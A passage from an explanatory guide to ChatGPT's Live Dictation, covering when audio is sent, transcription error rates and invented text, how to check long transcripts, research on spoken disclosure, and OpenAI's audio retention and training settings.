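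OpenAI has not named the model that runs Live Dictation or the June dictation model. It did report that the June model's word error rate was at least 10% lower than its predecessor's in the main languages tested. If the old model made 50 errors in a 1,000-word message, the June model would make 45 or fewer.

GPT-Live-Transcribe could plausibly be the model behind Live Dictation, because OpenAI built it for this kind of task. But OpenAI may use a different version in its own app, or one model for the live text and another for the final transcript. The model's published results for programmers are therefore only a rough guide to what ChatGPT users will get.

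### When the audio leaves the device

Crónica Viva's *OpenAI incorpora en ChatGPT el dictado en tiempo real* (2026) describes how ChatGPT used to record the whole message before sending it. In principle, then, the complete recording was on the user's device at some point before it was sent.

Live Dictation probably removes that moment. In describing the new version, Aubard mentions OpenAI models that transcribe dictated audio. If those models also produce the live text, the app must send sound while the person is still talking. This is an inference, because OpenAI does not say on its help page when sending begins, and the launch reports don't make it clear.

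The user's device could produce the live text. *Oído* shows that even a $5 chip can recognise speech, and many phones already do so for keyboard dictation. ChatGPT could show a draft from a small model on the phone, then send the audio to OpenAI for a better transcript. OpenAI has not announced this, and it would also have to work in browsers and on desktop computers.

Either way, OpenAI would receive the audio before the user has edited the text. If someone reads out a bank account number and the app sends audio in pieces a fifth of a second long, as in OpenAI's sample code, most of the number may reach the company before the speaker finishes saying it. Deleting the number from the message box would keep it out of the message, but OpenAI would already have received the audio. What it keeps depends on its storage rules.

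Hiding the live text probably makes no difference to what the app sends, since ChatGPT still needs the audio to produce the transcript.

The flight-mode test for keyboard dictation can also partly show where Live Dictation's text is produced. Users can start dictating harmless words, check that live text is appearing, then go offline and keep talking. If new words keep appearing for more than a few seconds, the device is producing them. If they stop, the text probably comes from OpenAI's servers, although the app might also be designed to stop when it loses its connection. Continued text would not prove that the audio stays private, because the app could send it once the connection returns.

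## Checking a long transcript

Speakers can catch some mistakes as the live text appears, but they still do most of the checking in the message box after the recording ends. How long that takes depends on how many words the software gets wrong and how many of those errors matter.

### Counting errors

Researchers usually measure the accuracy of a transcript by its word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words actually spoken

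Suppose someone says "Send the draft to Dr Nguyen by Friday at nine", and the transcript reads "Send draft to Dr Newman by Friday at nine". The speaker said ten words. "The" is missing, "Nguyen" became "Newman", and no words were added, so the error rate is (1 + 1 + 0) ÷ 10, or 20%.

Of the two errors, only the wrong name matters, because ChatGPT would understand the sentence without "the" but might write an email to a Dr Newman. The error-rate formula gives both errors the same weight, so a transcript with a low error rate can still contain a serious mistake. For example, losing the word "not" from a 1,500-word message adds less than 0.1 percentage points to the error rate.

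If the software gets 4% of the words wrong, the user has to find 60 errors in a 10-minute dictation of 1,500 words and 270 in a 45-minute dictation of 6,750 words.

The 4% is an assumption. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no independent accuracy test of Live Dictation.

### How much time correction takes back

Speaking is much faster than typing on a phone. In *Comparing Speech and Keyboard Text Entry for Short Messages in Two Languages* (2016), Ruan, Wobbrock and colleagues asked 48 university students to enter short phrases on an iPhone. The English speakers entered 153 words a minute by voice and 52 by keyboard, and the Mandarin speakers entered 123 and 43.

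The students copied phrases from the screen in a quiet room, so they didn't have to decide what to say or talk over noise. The researchers present the speeds as an upper bound for both methods. The speech recognition system came from the Chinese company Baidu, where two of the researchers worked at the time.

At the English speeds, 1,500 words take about 10 minutes to say and 29 minutes to type, so speaking saves 19 minutes. Reading the text back at 240 words a minute takes about 6 of those minutes. The table shows how much of the saving is left if each error takes 10 seconds to fix.

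| Word error rate | Errors in 1,500 words | Time to fix them all | Time still saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 30 | 5 minutes | About 8 minutes |
| 4% | 60 | 10 minutes | About 3 minutes |
| 8% | 120 | 20 minutes | None; typing is about 7 minutes faster |

This comparison understates the time dictation saves, because a typed draft also needs reading and correcting. Few people need to fix every error in a message to a chatbot. If only one error in five changes the meaning, a 4% error rate leaves 12 errors to fix. Fixing them takes 2 minutes, so dictation still saves about 11 minutes.

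Typing the corrections is usually best. Most of the students preferred the keyboard, and it improved their results. Older systems could also get a spoken correction wrong, leaving the user with another error to fix. Even after correction, the English text entered by voice had slightly more errors than the typed text (0.55% against 0.35%).

Composing a text is harder than copying one. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) cites speeds of 19 to 40 words a minute for typing original text and 125 to 175 for speech. That makes dictation look even better, but the comparison may be unfair because people who stop to think while composing at a keyboard would also do so while composing aloud.

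According to the paper, speakers can't rearrange a paragraph while composing it, as someone typing can, so they have to plan the argument beforehand or accept less revision. A dictated draft may therefore be longer and need more cutting.

### Error rates in recent tests

The 4% assumption may be too low for difficult recordings. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares 86 speech recognition systems on the same sets of recordings. The table gives word error rates from March 2026 for four of them. Short recordings last less than 30 seconds.

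| System | Short English recordings | Long English recordings | German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Labs Transcribe | 5.42% | 9.73% | 3.83% |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 5.83% | 7.32% | 2.67% |
| AssemblyAI Universal 3 Pro | 6.21% | 8.34% | 3.23% |
| OpenAI Whisper Large v3 | 7.44% | 11.2% | 4.81% |

Cohere's system had the lowest error rate on short English recordings, and ElevenLabs' had the lowest on the other two tests. Whisper's results don't show how well Live Dictation works.

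All four systems did worse on long English recordings than on short ones. Length could be one reason, but the material also differs. The long recordings include company earnings calls and interviews, in which people hesitate and repeat themselves, while the short ones include audiobooks and speeches to the European Parliament.

In a 45-minute dictation, an error rate of 7.32% would mean about 490 errors, and 11.2% would mean about 760. One person speaking clearly into a phone should get a more accurate transcript than an earnings call would, but someone rambling in a busy café may not.

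These rates also leave out mistakes that a reader would notice. Before counting errors, Srivastav and colleagues remove punctuation, capital letters and filler words such as "um". A transcript with no full stops could score a perfect 0%, even though the user would still have to divide it into sentences.

### Other languages, accents and noise

In the tests of the five other European languages, people were reading aloud, which is easier to transcribe than unplanned speech, so the low error rates don't show that the software transcribes French better than English. Comparisons between languages on the same test are more informative. Cohere's system had an error rate of 2.81% in Spanish and 5.60% in Portuguese, so Portuguese speakers would have about twice as many errors to correct.

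Some differences in error rates between languages come from how researchers count errors. German writes "Spracherkennung" (speech recognition) as one word. If the software writes it as two, a simple count includes one wrong word and one added word, even though the meaning is the same. *OpenWER* (Kuhn and Zimmermann, 2026) adapted the counting rules to each of 52 languages and dealt with compound words separately, which lowered the measured error rate by as much as 25 percentage points compared with common tools.

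Someone with a strong regional accent also can't work out their own error rate from an average of hundreds of voices. OpenAI reported that the dictation model it released in June 2026 improved on accented English, Japanese, Korean, Chinese, Urdu and Vietnamese, and on long recordings in Spanish, French, Italian and Portuguese. It also said the model better handled noisy places, whispering, combinations of letters and numbers, and people who switch languages as they speak. It gave no separate error rates for any of these, so users can't tell how large the remaining gaps in accuracy are.

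A user can roughly estimate the error rate by dictating 200 words of their own writing to ChatGPT and comparing the transcript with the original. Eight errors would be a rate of 4%, but with so short a sample, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 2% to 8%. It will probably be higher for unplanned speech. The test is still useful for finding names and terms that the software gets wrong every time.

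### Words nobody said

Sometimes a model adds words that don't correspond to anything in the recording, which researchers call hallucination. This differs from an ordinary recognition error, such as writing "Newman" for "Nguyen" because the names sound somewhat alike. Hallucinated text is harder to notice because it may be a fluent sentence that fits the subject.

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke and colleagues, 2024) found that about 1% of the Whisper transcripts examined contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Of these inventions, 38% were harmful, for example because they added violence or false claims about a person. The problem was more common when speakers paused for longer, which is a concern for anyone who stops to think while dictating.

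Later work found the same problem in models other than Whisper. *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including four versions of Whisper, on English earnings calls with speakers from 27 countries. Paid annotators listened to 3,611 short clips and marked words in the transcripts that weren't in the audio. They found invented text from all seven models.

On average, the annotators found invented text in 31% of a model's transcripts. This is far above the everyday rate because the researchers chose clips on which the models disagreed most. The differences between models are more useful. Whisper Large v2 invented text in 43.8% of the clips and its successor, Large v3, in 23.8%, so newer models can reduce the problem without eliminating it.

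On average, ten phrases per model, typically short ones like "thank you", "okay" and "you", accounted for 55% of the inventions. But when a language model rated how much each invention changed the meaning, it put more than a quarter of every speech model's inventions in the most severe category.

Barański and colleagues found invented text even in transcripts with a word error rate of 6.25%, or one error in 16 words. The best automatic detector they tested on Whisper Large v3 found only 58.5% of the transcripts with invented text, and nearly half of its warnings were false alarms.

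On ordinary test recordings, invented text is much rarer. *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) reports these rates for four current models:

| Type of speech | Share of samples with invented text |
|---|---|
| English | 0.014% |
| Mandarin | 0.018 to 0.053% |
| Dialect | 0.12 to 0.23% |
| Two languages mixed together | 0.32 to 0.40% |

If each sample lasts 10 seconds, a 45-minute dictation contains 270 samples. At the English rate, about one such dictation in 26 would contain invented text. Someone who mixes languages would get, on average, about one instance of invented text per dictation.

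Noise can sharply raise the rate of invented text. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) compares two models on European Parliament speeches and on CALLHOME, a noisier set of telephone conversations. Invented text was consistently rare in the speeches but affected up to 20% of the telephone samples.

The studies use different definitions and recordings, so the fall from 1% in 2024 to 0.014% in 2026 doesn't measure progress. It helps to move somewhere quiet and to pause or stop the recording during a long break. An unexpected "thank you" at the end of a transcript is probably harmless, but a new sentence in the middle of a medical history could do harm.

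### A checking procedure

These steps are for a dictation that someone will act on, such as a work email, a complaint or a description of symptoms. A casual question needs only a quick look.

1. **Before recording, write down the names, dates and figures that the message must include.** This list makes missing items easier to spot later.
2. **During the recording, watch only the names and numbers.** Give each word a second or two to settle. If a name is wrong, note it and keep talking.
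3. **After stopping, read the whole text before sending it.** Correct anything that changes the meaning, and delete sentences you don't remember saying.
4. **Go through it again for negations, doses, dates and amounts only.** Compare them with the list, or with the original document or medicine label.
5. **Save a copy of the corrected text before asking ChatGPT to tidy it.**

Live text can't replace the reading in step 3, because people read little of it while they speak. *Desirable Unfamiliarity* (2025) tracked the eye movements of 20 people using five dictation displays, including plain live text. With every display, participants spent only 7 to 11% of their speaking time actively reading. In a 10-minute dictation, that is about 40 to 65 seconds, enough to read perhaps 170 to 260 of the 1,500 words.

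Batista also recommends checking names, numbers and technical terms before sending. The separate pass in step 4 is worthwhile because errors in these details often leave a perfectly normal sentence:

| What to check | What the speaker said | What the transcript might contain | A way to catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | "I am not allergic to penicillin" | "I am allergic to penicillin" | Also say "penicillin is safe for me" |
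| Dose | "Fifteen milligrams" | "50 milligrams" | Add "one five" |
| Date | "Tuesday the eighth of December" | "Tuesday the 18th of December" | Check that the day and date match |
| Amount | "Thirteen hundred pounds" | "£30,000" | Compare it with the invoice |

Searching the text for "not" won't find a "not" that is missing, so the user has to read each important sentence and check that it matches what they meant. This is easiest right after speaking, so it makes sense to check a long dictation in parts. A 5-minute part contains about 750 words and, at a 4% error rate, about 30 errors.

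A long transcript can be easier to check in a word processor. When the user pastes it back into ChatGPT, anything over 10,000 characters (roughly 1,700 words, or 11 minutes of speech) becomes an attachment, according to OpenAI. Clicking "Show in text field" turns the attachment back into ordinary text for a final check.

### Asking ChatGPT to tidy the text

Tidying a transcript can introduce new errors. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026) tests how typing and dictation errors affect five language models on six sets of tasks. The rewriting that dictation tools apply to speech did the most harm of anything the researchers measured. They advise toolmakers not to restructure what people say, to remove hesitations sparingly and to leave words that sound alike unchanged.

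The researchers simulated the errors in text instead of recording speech, so the study can't show how often ChatGPT would damage a real dictation. It does support making as few changes as possible. A cautious request would be: "Add punctuation and paragraph breaks. Don't change any names, numbers or negatives. List any words that look like transcription errors, but don't correct them."

ChatGPT treats a dictated message as text, so at this stage it can only guess which words are wrong. It has no basis for correcting "Dr Newman" unless the correct name appears elsewhere in the chat. Polishing the transcript may make the error harder to notice, because readers tend to trust clean prose.

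Users may also be too willing to accept changes. In *Desirable Unfamiliarity*, participants found a summary written by a language model easier to read than the other displays and preferred it, although it introduced words they hadn't said. Added words are fine in brainstorming notes, but not in a witness statement or a quotation. If the earlier text is saved, the user can compare the two versions and restore the original wording.

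### Lost recordings

A failed dictation can leave no transcript to check. Before the November launch, a user posted *Bug report on ChatGPT, Dictate button* on OpenAI's forum, describing how they had lost dictated speech on an iPhone, on a Mac and in web browsers.

On the iPhone, the timer sometimes started at a negative number, such as minus 5,000 seconds. ChatGPT then reported that the dictation must be longer than one second, and the user lost everything they had said. On the Mac and the web, dictations of 30 seconds or more could disappear without an error message. The user found no way to retry or to recover the audio, and asked OpenAI to save a temporary audio file until the transcription succeeded.

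One report can't show how common these failures were. OpenAI may also have fixed them since, and that could be what it meant by "more reliable".

Dictating in parts limits how much a failure can erase. If every minute carries a 0.1% chance of a failure that wipes out the whole recording, a single 45-minute dictation has a 4.4% chance of being lost entirely. With nine 5-minute parts, the chance that at least one fails is about the same, but the speaker would usually lose only 5 minutes.

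If failures happen when a recording starts or ends, nine 5-minute recordings would fail more often than one 45-minute recording because they have more starts and ends. But each failure would mean repeating only 5 minutes. For most people, doing that now and then is better than a small chance of having to repeat all 45.

Parts of 5 to 10 minutes are a reasonable compromise. Several habits make them safer:

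- Start with a test sentence and open the live text to make sure that words are appearing.
- Glance at the screen from time to time. If the text has stopped growing, stop talking.
- Copy each finished part into a notes app before starting the next one.
- Use a stable connection, and avoid switching apps or taking calls while recording.
- For something impossible to repeat, such as an account of an accident while the memory is fresh, run a separate recorder as well.

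## Deciding what to say aloud

Even an accurate transcript can contain things the speaker later regrets sharing. In the Gizmodo article of 19 November 2026, Wright argues that Live Dictation makes this more likely. The argument has four steps:

1. Without the 10-minute limit, people will talk to ChatGPT for longer.
2. People deliberate less when they speak than when they type.
3. They will therefore reveal more.
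4. OpenAI can store what they reveal and may use it for training.

Wright says only that the update "could conceivably encourage oversharing". The concern comes partly from Wright's own habits. Typing a prompt imposes some care, which often disappears when Wright starts talking. Wright worries most about people who use ChatGPT in place of a therapist, because they could easily slip into a stream of consciousness.

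OpenAI's video about the best man's speech fits this argument, since the actor rambles instead of sorting through his memories first. Many of those memories are also private to the friend, who isn't there to object. But the video is an advertisement, so it shows how OpenAI promotes the feature and is weak evidence of how people use it.

The fourth step depends largely on the user's settings, although OpenAI keeps dictated audio with the chat regardless of those settings. The other three are claims about how people behave.

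### Whether people will talk for longer

OpenAI has published no figures on how long people dictate, before or after the change. The closest evidence is an anecdote about ChatGPT Voice. Atty Eleti, who leads that product, told reporters in July about 30- to 40-minute conversations with it during walks, according to Quartz (2026), but those times include ChatGPT's replies.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports better data from a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with a more expressive one, and asked them all to use it for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day, neutral-voice users 5.56 and expressive-voice users 6.16.

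Voice users spent 28 to 42% longer with the chatbot. Listening to an answer usually takes longer than reading it, so they did not necessarily say more.

People who talk for six minutes a day would never have reached a 10-minute limit, so removing it changes nothing for them. The heaviest user in the trial averaged almost 28 minutes a day. If the new version leads to much longer recordings, they will probably come from people like this user.

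People also speak faster than they type. At the phone speeds that Ruan and colleagues measured, someone would speak about 765 words in five minutes or type about 260. They could therefore reveal more by speaking without being any less careful.

However, people don't always give longer answers when they speak. Melzner, Bonezzi and Meyvis, in *Speaking in Private*, asked people survey questions about themselves and counted the words in their answers:

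| Study | Participants | Typed answers | Spoken answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 175 | 6.5 words | 5.7 words; 4.2 in a separate speech-transcription group |
| 2 | 223 | 3.0 words | 5.2 words |
| 3 | 113 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Only the second study found that people said significantly more than they typed. The answers were a few words long, so they are weak evidence about a 20-minute monologue.

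### Whether people think less before they speak

This is the best-supported step. Berger, Rocklage and Packard (2022), in *Expression Modalities*, ran six studies and found that people express opinions less emotionally in writing than in speech. They attribute this to writers having more time to consider their words.

In the first study, the researchers compared 110 spoken reviews on YouTube with 110 written ones on Amazon, covering the same 10 products. They measured emotion with a list of 1,541 rated words. "Amazing," for example, is about as positive as "excellent" but expresses more feeling. People who make videos may simply be more excitable than people who write reviews, so the researchers then ran controlled experiments, three of which tested the role of deliberation.

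Dictation seems closer to speech than to writing, even though nobody is waiting for a reply. Berger and colleagues point out that people leaving a voicemail tend to talk more or less continuously, without stopping to plan, and that text produced by voice-to-text software still starts as speech.

A message can be emotional without being private. A speaker can rave about a pair of headphones and reveal nothing personal, while a calm statement like "I was diagnosed in March" is very revealing. The studies support Wright's claim about deliberation, but they don't show that people disclose more when they deliberate less.

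People aren't always careful when they type, either. *Why Smartphones Are Digital Truth Serum* (American Marketing Association, 2020) describes an analysis of 369,161 tweets and 10,185 restaurant reviews, which found that people revealed more about themselves on smartphones than on PCs. Many people who dictate to ChatGPT would otherwise type on a phone, so dictation may reduce their caution less than a comparison with a desktop keyboard would suggest.

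### The 33% rise in trust

Wright cites a study by the London School of Economics and Jabra, a Danish audio company, as evidence that people are more open when they speak to AI. In Jabra's *Beyond the keyboard*, 171 knowledge workers aged 18 to 70 used generative AI for creative and persuasive tasks, by voice or by text. Trust was 33% higher with voice than with text.

Jabra defines trust as how comfortable and confident participants felt in the interaction. It gives no scale, starting score or significance test for the 33% figure. On a seven-point scale, a 33% increase could be a rise from 3 to 4, or a rise from 1.5 to 2 that would still leave people distrustful.

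Jabra also sells headsets, and in the report it predicts that voice AI will be mainstream by 2028 and tells employers to provide professional-grade audio equipment. This doesn't make the figure wrong, and Jabra did publish some results that don't help its case. Only 14% of participants preferred voice to typing, and on some tasks those who preferred voice scored 5.5 out of 10, compared with 6.9 for typing.

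The bigger problem is that how much people trust a chatbot may not match how much they tell it. Someone may trust ChatGPT's spreadsheet advice and never mention their family, and someone desperate for help may confide in a chatbot they don't trust. Jabra did not measure how much personal information people gave away. One participant liked being able to speak "without overthinking", which is close to Wright's point. Another worried that an employer might use their voice data against them.

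### Experiments on spoken and typed disclosure

In *Trusting in Machines*, Schroeder and Schroeder (2018) came closer to measuring disclosure. They recruited 304 adults on a street corner near a Californian university and had them talk or type to Cleverbot, an older chatbot, on a phone. Cleverbot replied aloud to some people and in text to others.

Afterwards, participants ticked which of 12 things they would let Cleverbot have, including their location, email, home address and credit card number. Those who had talked ticked 6.45 on average, 17% more than the 5.53 ticked by those who had typed. The difference was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.009).

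Whether Cleverbot replied aloud or in text made no difference, so the result is relevant to dictation, in which the user speaks and ChatGPT normally answers in text. Talking made people more willing to share but had no effect on how much they said they trusted Cleverbot, which is another reason not to treat the Jabra figure as a measure of disclosure.

Still, nobody in the experiment handed over any data. Participants ticked boxes for items such as a credit card number, which is very different from describing a marriage. Their average age was 23, and the conversations mostly consisted of four set questions, such as "Tell me a joke".

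The MIT and OpenAI trial examined real conversations and found the opposite. Fang and colleagues had a language model rate how much information, thought and feeling each participant disclosed. Text users disclosed more than people using either voice, and showed the most signs of sharing problems and seeking support.

The 11 researchers, four of whom worked at OpenAI, suggest that typing may feel more private, especially in public, but they didn't record where people used the chatbot. ChatGPT's own behaviour could be another cause. About 47% of its text replies were empathetic, compared with 43% in the expressive voice and 29% in the neutral one. It can also cut people off in a spoken conversation before they finish a thought.

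This result is strong evidence that people don't always reveal more when they speak, but weaker evidence about dictation, because ChatGPT doesn't interrupt a dictated message or answer it aloud. The third step of Wright's argument remains plausible but unproven until someone tests it directly by asking people the same personal questions, randomly assigning them to type or use Live Dictation, and comparing what they disclose.

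Where people dictate may explain some of the disagreement. *How Communication Mediums Shape the Message* proposes that a medium affects what people say through how much time they have to deliberate and how aware they are of an audience. Someone dictating alone in a parked car has little time to plan and no audience, so they may reveal a lot. On a crowded train, the other passengers may make them more careful than they would be when typing.

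*Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) analysed real ChatGPT conversations and found personal information in more than 35% of exchanges when people treated the chatbot as a companion, compared with 18 to 20% when they used it as an adviser or assistant. More than half of conversations about mental health contained personal data. Over time, more participants shared such data, and they shared more kinds of it. Regular users who start talking about their feelings therefore have reason to be careful about what they reveal, whether they type or speak.

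According to *Speaking in Private*, people also expect stricter privacy for speech than for text, partly because they feel more ownership of what they say. In a further experiment, 174 people searched Google by voice or keyboard and later saw an advert supposedly based on their searches. Those who had spoken were less interested in the advertised restaurant, scoring 3.47 out of 7, against 3.94 for those who had typed. So people may object more strongly to a company reusing what they say than what they type, even if they reveal no more by speaking.

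### Whether live text and editing help

Seeing the words appear could make people more careful. *Listening speaks to our intuition while reading promotes analytic thought* reports five experiments, with 1,243 people, showing that people think more analytically about written information than spoken information. A speaker who sees "my sister's drinking" on the screen might decide to say less about it. In the first study by Melzner and colleagues, the speech-transcription group also gave the shortest answers, but one small result about very short answers isn't conclusive.

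But live text may not help much. The reading experiments tested how people handle information they are given, while someone dictating is busy composing. *Desirable Unfamiliarity* used eye tracking and found that speakers read little of the text while they talk. Live text can stop someone from adding to a disclosure, but it can't prevent the first one because the words appear only after the speaker has said them.

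Users can also cut private details before sending. This keeps those details out of the message and ChatGPT's answer, but OpenAI has already received them in the audio.

### People who find typing hard

Long dictation helps people who find typing or spelling difficult, which advice to "just type it" ignores. A person with arthritis, a hand tremor or a broken wrist may type 10 words a minute. At that speed, a 1,500-word message takes two and a half hours, compared with about 10 minutes of speech. Someone with dyslexia may speak fluently but struggle to spell. The old limit forced these users to stop and restart, which could be difficult for someone who has trouble pressing a small button.

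Multilingual users may find it easier to speak a language than to type it, according to one participant in *A Design Study on Voice-based Interaction for Immersive Network Visualization and Analysis* (2026), a small study of people giving commands to a data display. Another participant said that texting "forces me to say less of what I want".

That second remark describes both a benefit and a risk. Someone who no longer has to summarise can explain a complicated problem properly, but may also include details a summary would have left out.

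Some people find both typing and speaking hard. Parkinson's disease, for example, can affect a person's hands and make their speech less clear, so they may have more transcription errors to correct. For people who depend on dictation, planning what to leave out is more practical than typing. They can also use keyboard dictation, which sends ChatGPT the text without the recording.

### What a voice reveals beyond the words

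The text "I'm fine, just a bit tired" looks the same whoever says it, but a recording also contains the speaker's voice and any background noise. Anderson's *How Voice Technology Influences What We Reveal About Ourselves* describes research on what companies could infer from such sounds, including the speaker's emotions, health, ethnicity, personality and identity. Background noise may reveal a crying baby or a hospital announcement.

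How well software can do this depends on the trait:

- **Identity.** Desplanques and colleagues (2020), in *ECAPA-TDNN*, tested software that decides whether two clips come from the same person. On recordings of celebrities, the error rate was 0.87%, both for wrongly matching different people and for missing a true match. To put a name to a voice, the software still needs a named recording to compare it with.
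- **Age.** In *Speech-based Age and Gender Prediction with Transformers* (2023), Burkhardt and colleagues estimated age with an average error of 7.1 to 10.8 years, depending on the recordings. That is enough to distinguish most teenagers from most pensioners, but not a 35-year-old from a 42-year-old.
- **Accent.** *CommonAccent* (2023) reports up to 95% accuracy in classifying English accents, using recordings of people reading sentences aloud. An accent may suggest where someone grew up, but many people have moved or have a mixed accent.
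- **Mood.** Accuracy varies too much for one figure to be useful. Software does much better with actors performing anger or joy than with everyday speech, in which even human listeners often disagree.
- **Illness.** Mazur and colleagues (2025) tested a commercial tool that looks for signs of moderate to severe depression in at least 25 seconds of speech. It detected 71.3% of the people whose questionnaire answers indicated depression, and correctly cleared 73.5% of the others.

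The last result is less useful than it sounds. If 100 people in a group of 1,000 had moderate to severe depression, the tool would flag about 71 of them and about 239 of the other 900. More than three-quarters of the people it flagged would not have the condition.

A wrong inference can do as much harm as a correct one, for instance if an insurer or employer acts on it. These studies show why a recording is more sensitive than its transcript, but none of them tested ChatGPT, and they aren't evidence that OpenAI draws such inferences from dictated audio. Removing a name from a story doesn't make the recording anonymous, because it still contains the speaker's voice and is linked to the account used to upload it.

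### What to leave out

It is safest to decide what to say before pressing the microphone icon. Making a short note first gives the speaker some of the deliberation that writing provides. The Keller Center's *Speaking or Writing?*, a summary of research by Berger and colleagues, advises people who have to speak to think for a few moments first, because this makes what they say less emotional.

For each private detail, the speaker can ask:

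1. **Would ChatGPT's answer be worse without it?** If not, leave it out.
2. **Would a vaguer version work?** If so, say "my manager" instead of the manager's name, or "last spring" instead of the date.
3. **Would it cause serious harm if someone else heard the recording?** If so, don't dictate it into ChatGPT. Typing or keyboard dictation avoids the recording, but OpenAI still receives the words. Some things are better kept for a doctor, a lawyer or a trusted friend.

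Here is how the test works in three common situations:

| Situation | Say | Make vaguer | Leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A health question | Age, symptoms, when they started, medicines and doses | The clinic, as "my doctor" | Name, date of birth, patient number |
| A work dispute | What happened, in what order, and the relevant rule | People, by role; the employer, by industry | Customer data, trade secrets, a lawyer's advice |
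| A story about a friend | Events suitable for the wedding guests | The friend's name and workplace | The friend's health, debts and past relationships |

Someone rambling through a health question might say, "I'm Anna Reed, I'm 34, I work at the council, and Dr Patel at Park Road put me on 50 milligrams of sertraline after my divorce, and now I keep getting headaches." A better version is, "I'm 34. I started taking 50 milligrams of sertraline two weeks ago, and I've had headaches since. Is that common, and when should I see a doctor?"

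The second version leaves out the name, employer, doctor and divorce but keeps everything ChatGPT needs. Cutting too much can be dangerous because age, pregnancy, allergies and other medicines can all change the answer. Anyone who doesn't want OpenAI to know about them should ask a pharmacist or doctor instead of dictating an incomplete question. The medicine alone may suggest a diagnosis, and anyone who would be harmed if it became known should at least avoid making a recording.

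Anger makes people add details that don't help their case. An employee challenging a shift change might need to say that they complained on 3 November, that their manager changed their hours a week later, and that the contract requires four weeks' notice. They don't need to name the colleague who supported them or speculate about the manager's drinking.

The employee should also assume that a court could order them to disclose the chat if the dispute ended in a lawsuit. Sharing a lawyer's advice with an outside company may put the confidentiality of that advice at risk, so the employee should leave it out completely. A more immediate problem with dictating at work is that colleagues might overhear.

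The actor in OpenAI's video could leave out any story he wouldn't tell the wedding guests, since ChatGPT doesn't need it to write the speech. That would let him mention the time the two friends got lost on a camping trip, but not the friend's stay in rehab, even as background to explain how close they are.

He can call the groom "Sam" throughout and put in the real name after copying the finished speech into another app. A false name won't hide the groom from anyone who already knows the story, so the choice of stories matters more. If he isn't sure about one, he can ask the groom before dictating it. If asking would spoil the surprise, he can leave the story out of the recording and write that part himself.

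## Controlling what OpenAI keeps and trains on

When a user dictates a message to ChatGPT, OpenAI gets an audio clip and a transcript. The user can edit the transcript before sending it, and only the text they send joins the chat. The clip still contains everything the microphone picked up, including any words they deleted.

OpenAI has separate training settings for the two, with opposite defaults. Neither setting affects what OpenAI stores while the chat exists, but sharing audio can let OpenAI keep a clip after the user deletes the chat.

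### How long OpenAI keeps each one

OpenAI keeps dictated audio for as long as the chat is in the user's history. This rule has no time limit, so a clip recorded in December 2026 could still be on OpenAI's servers in 2030 if the user never deletes the chat. After the user deletes it, OpenAI deletes the clip within 30 days, unless:

- it needs the clip for security reasons;
- it has a legal reason to keep it; or
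- the user had shared their audio for training, and OpenAI had already disassociated the clip from their account.

"Disassociated" means that OpenAI no longer links the clip to the account. Sharing a clip isn't enough to meet the third exception, so if the user deletes the chat before OpenAI has disassociated the clip, the 30-day rule should still apply.

OpenAI listed these rules in June 2026, before it launched Live Dictation. The day after the launch, Wright quoted OpenAI's sentence on audio training, and its wording had not changed. That doesn't confirm that the retention rule also stayed the same, so anyone with a sensitive recording should check OpenAI's current dictation help page.

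The transcript follows the rules for ordinary chats. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a deleted chat disappears from the user's account immediately, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. OpenAI can similarly keep a chat for security or legal reasons, or if it has already removed identifying details and detached the chat from the account.

Not even OpenAI's support staff can restore a deleted chat, so users should copy any draft they still need before deleting the chat. As with uploaded audio, they have to delete any copy in Library or Space separately.

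### A 40-minute dictation, from recording to deletion

Suppose someone dictates for 40 minutes on 1 December 2026, sends the message, and deletes the chat on 10 December. The table compares a clip the user never shared with one the user shared and OpenAI detached on 5 December (an example date).

| Date | Clip not shared | Clip shared and detached | Transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 December | OpenAI stores it with the chat | OpenAI stores it with the chat | Joins the chat |
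| 5 December | No change | OpenAI detaches it from the account | No change |
| 10 December | The 30-day period starts | Deleting the chat no longer affects it | Disappears from the user's account |
| 9 January 2027 | Last day for OpenAI to delete it | OpenAI may still have it, with no end date | Last day for OpenAI to delete it, unless an exception applies |

OpenAI may therefore hold the unshared clip for up to 39 days. Deleting the chat on 1 December would have brought the deadline forward to 31 December.

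Deleting a chat quickly may also prevent OpenAI from detaching a shared clip, but OpenAI doesn't say how soon it detaches clips. It could take a few minutes or a month. Turning off audio sharing before recording is much safer.

On a personal account with the default settings, OpenAI may train on the transcript but not the audio. If OpenAI had already detached a copy of the transcript by 10 December, that copy could remain after the recording was gone.

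### What OpenAI may train on

The setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on by default for personal Free, Plus and Pro accounts, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. It lets OpenAI train on the user's prompts and ChatGPT's replies, among other content. A dictated message becomes an ordinary prompt once the user sends it, so the setting covers the transcript. OpenAI doesn't mention the Go plan when it gives this default, so Go subscribers would need to check theirs.

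A second setting, "Include your audio recordings", covers the clip. OpenAI says it may train on dictated audio if a consumer has "chosen to share" it, which implies that sharing is off until the user turns it on. *Privacy settings in ChatGPT*, a guide from the security software company Kaspersky, also lists the setting as off by default. Some people may have turned it on and forgotten, so the setting is worth checking before a long dictation.

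With the defaults, then, OpenAI may train on what a person says but not on their voice.

OpenAI may use shared recordings for more than training. Its *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that shared content helps improve both the general abilities and the safety of its models. The safety work could include tests that use shared recordings, for example to check how a model responds to different voices.

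Opting out of training applies to new conversations, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*. Kaspersky warns that once OpenAI has used a message to train a model, the user can't have it removed from that model.

### Whether longer dictation is a "goldmine"

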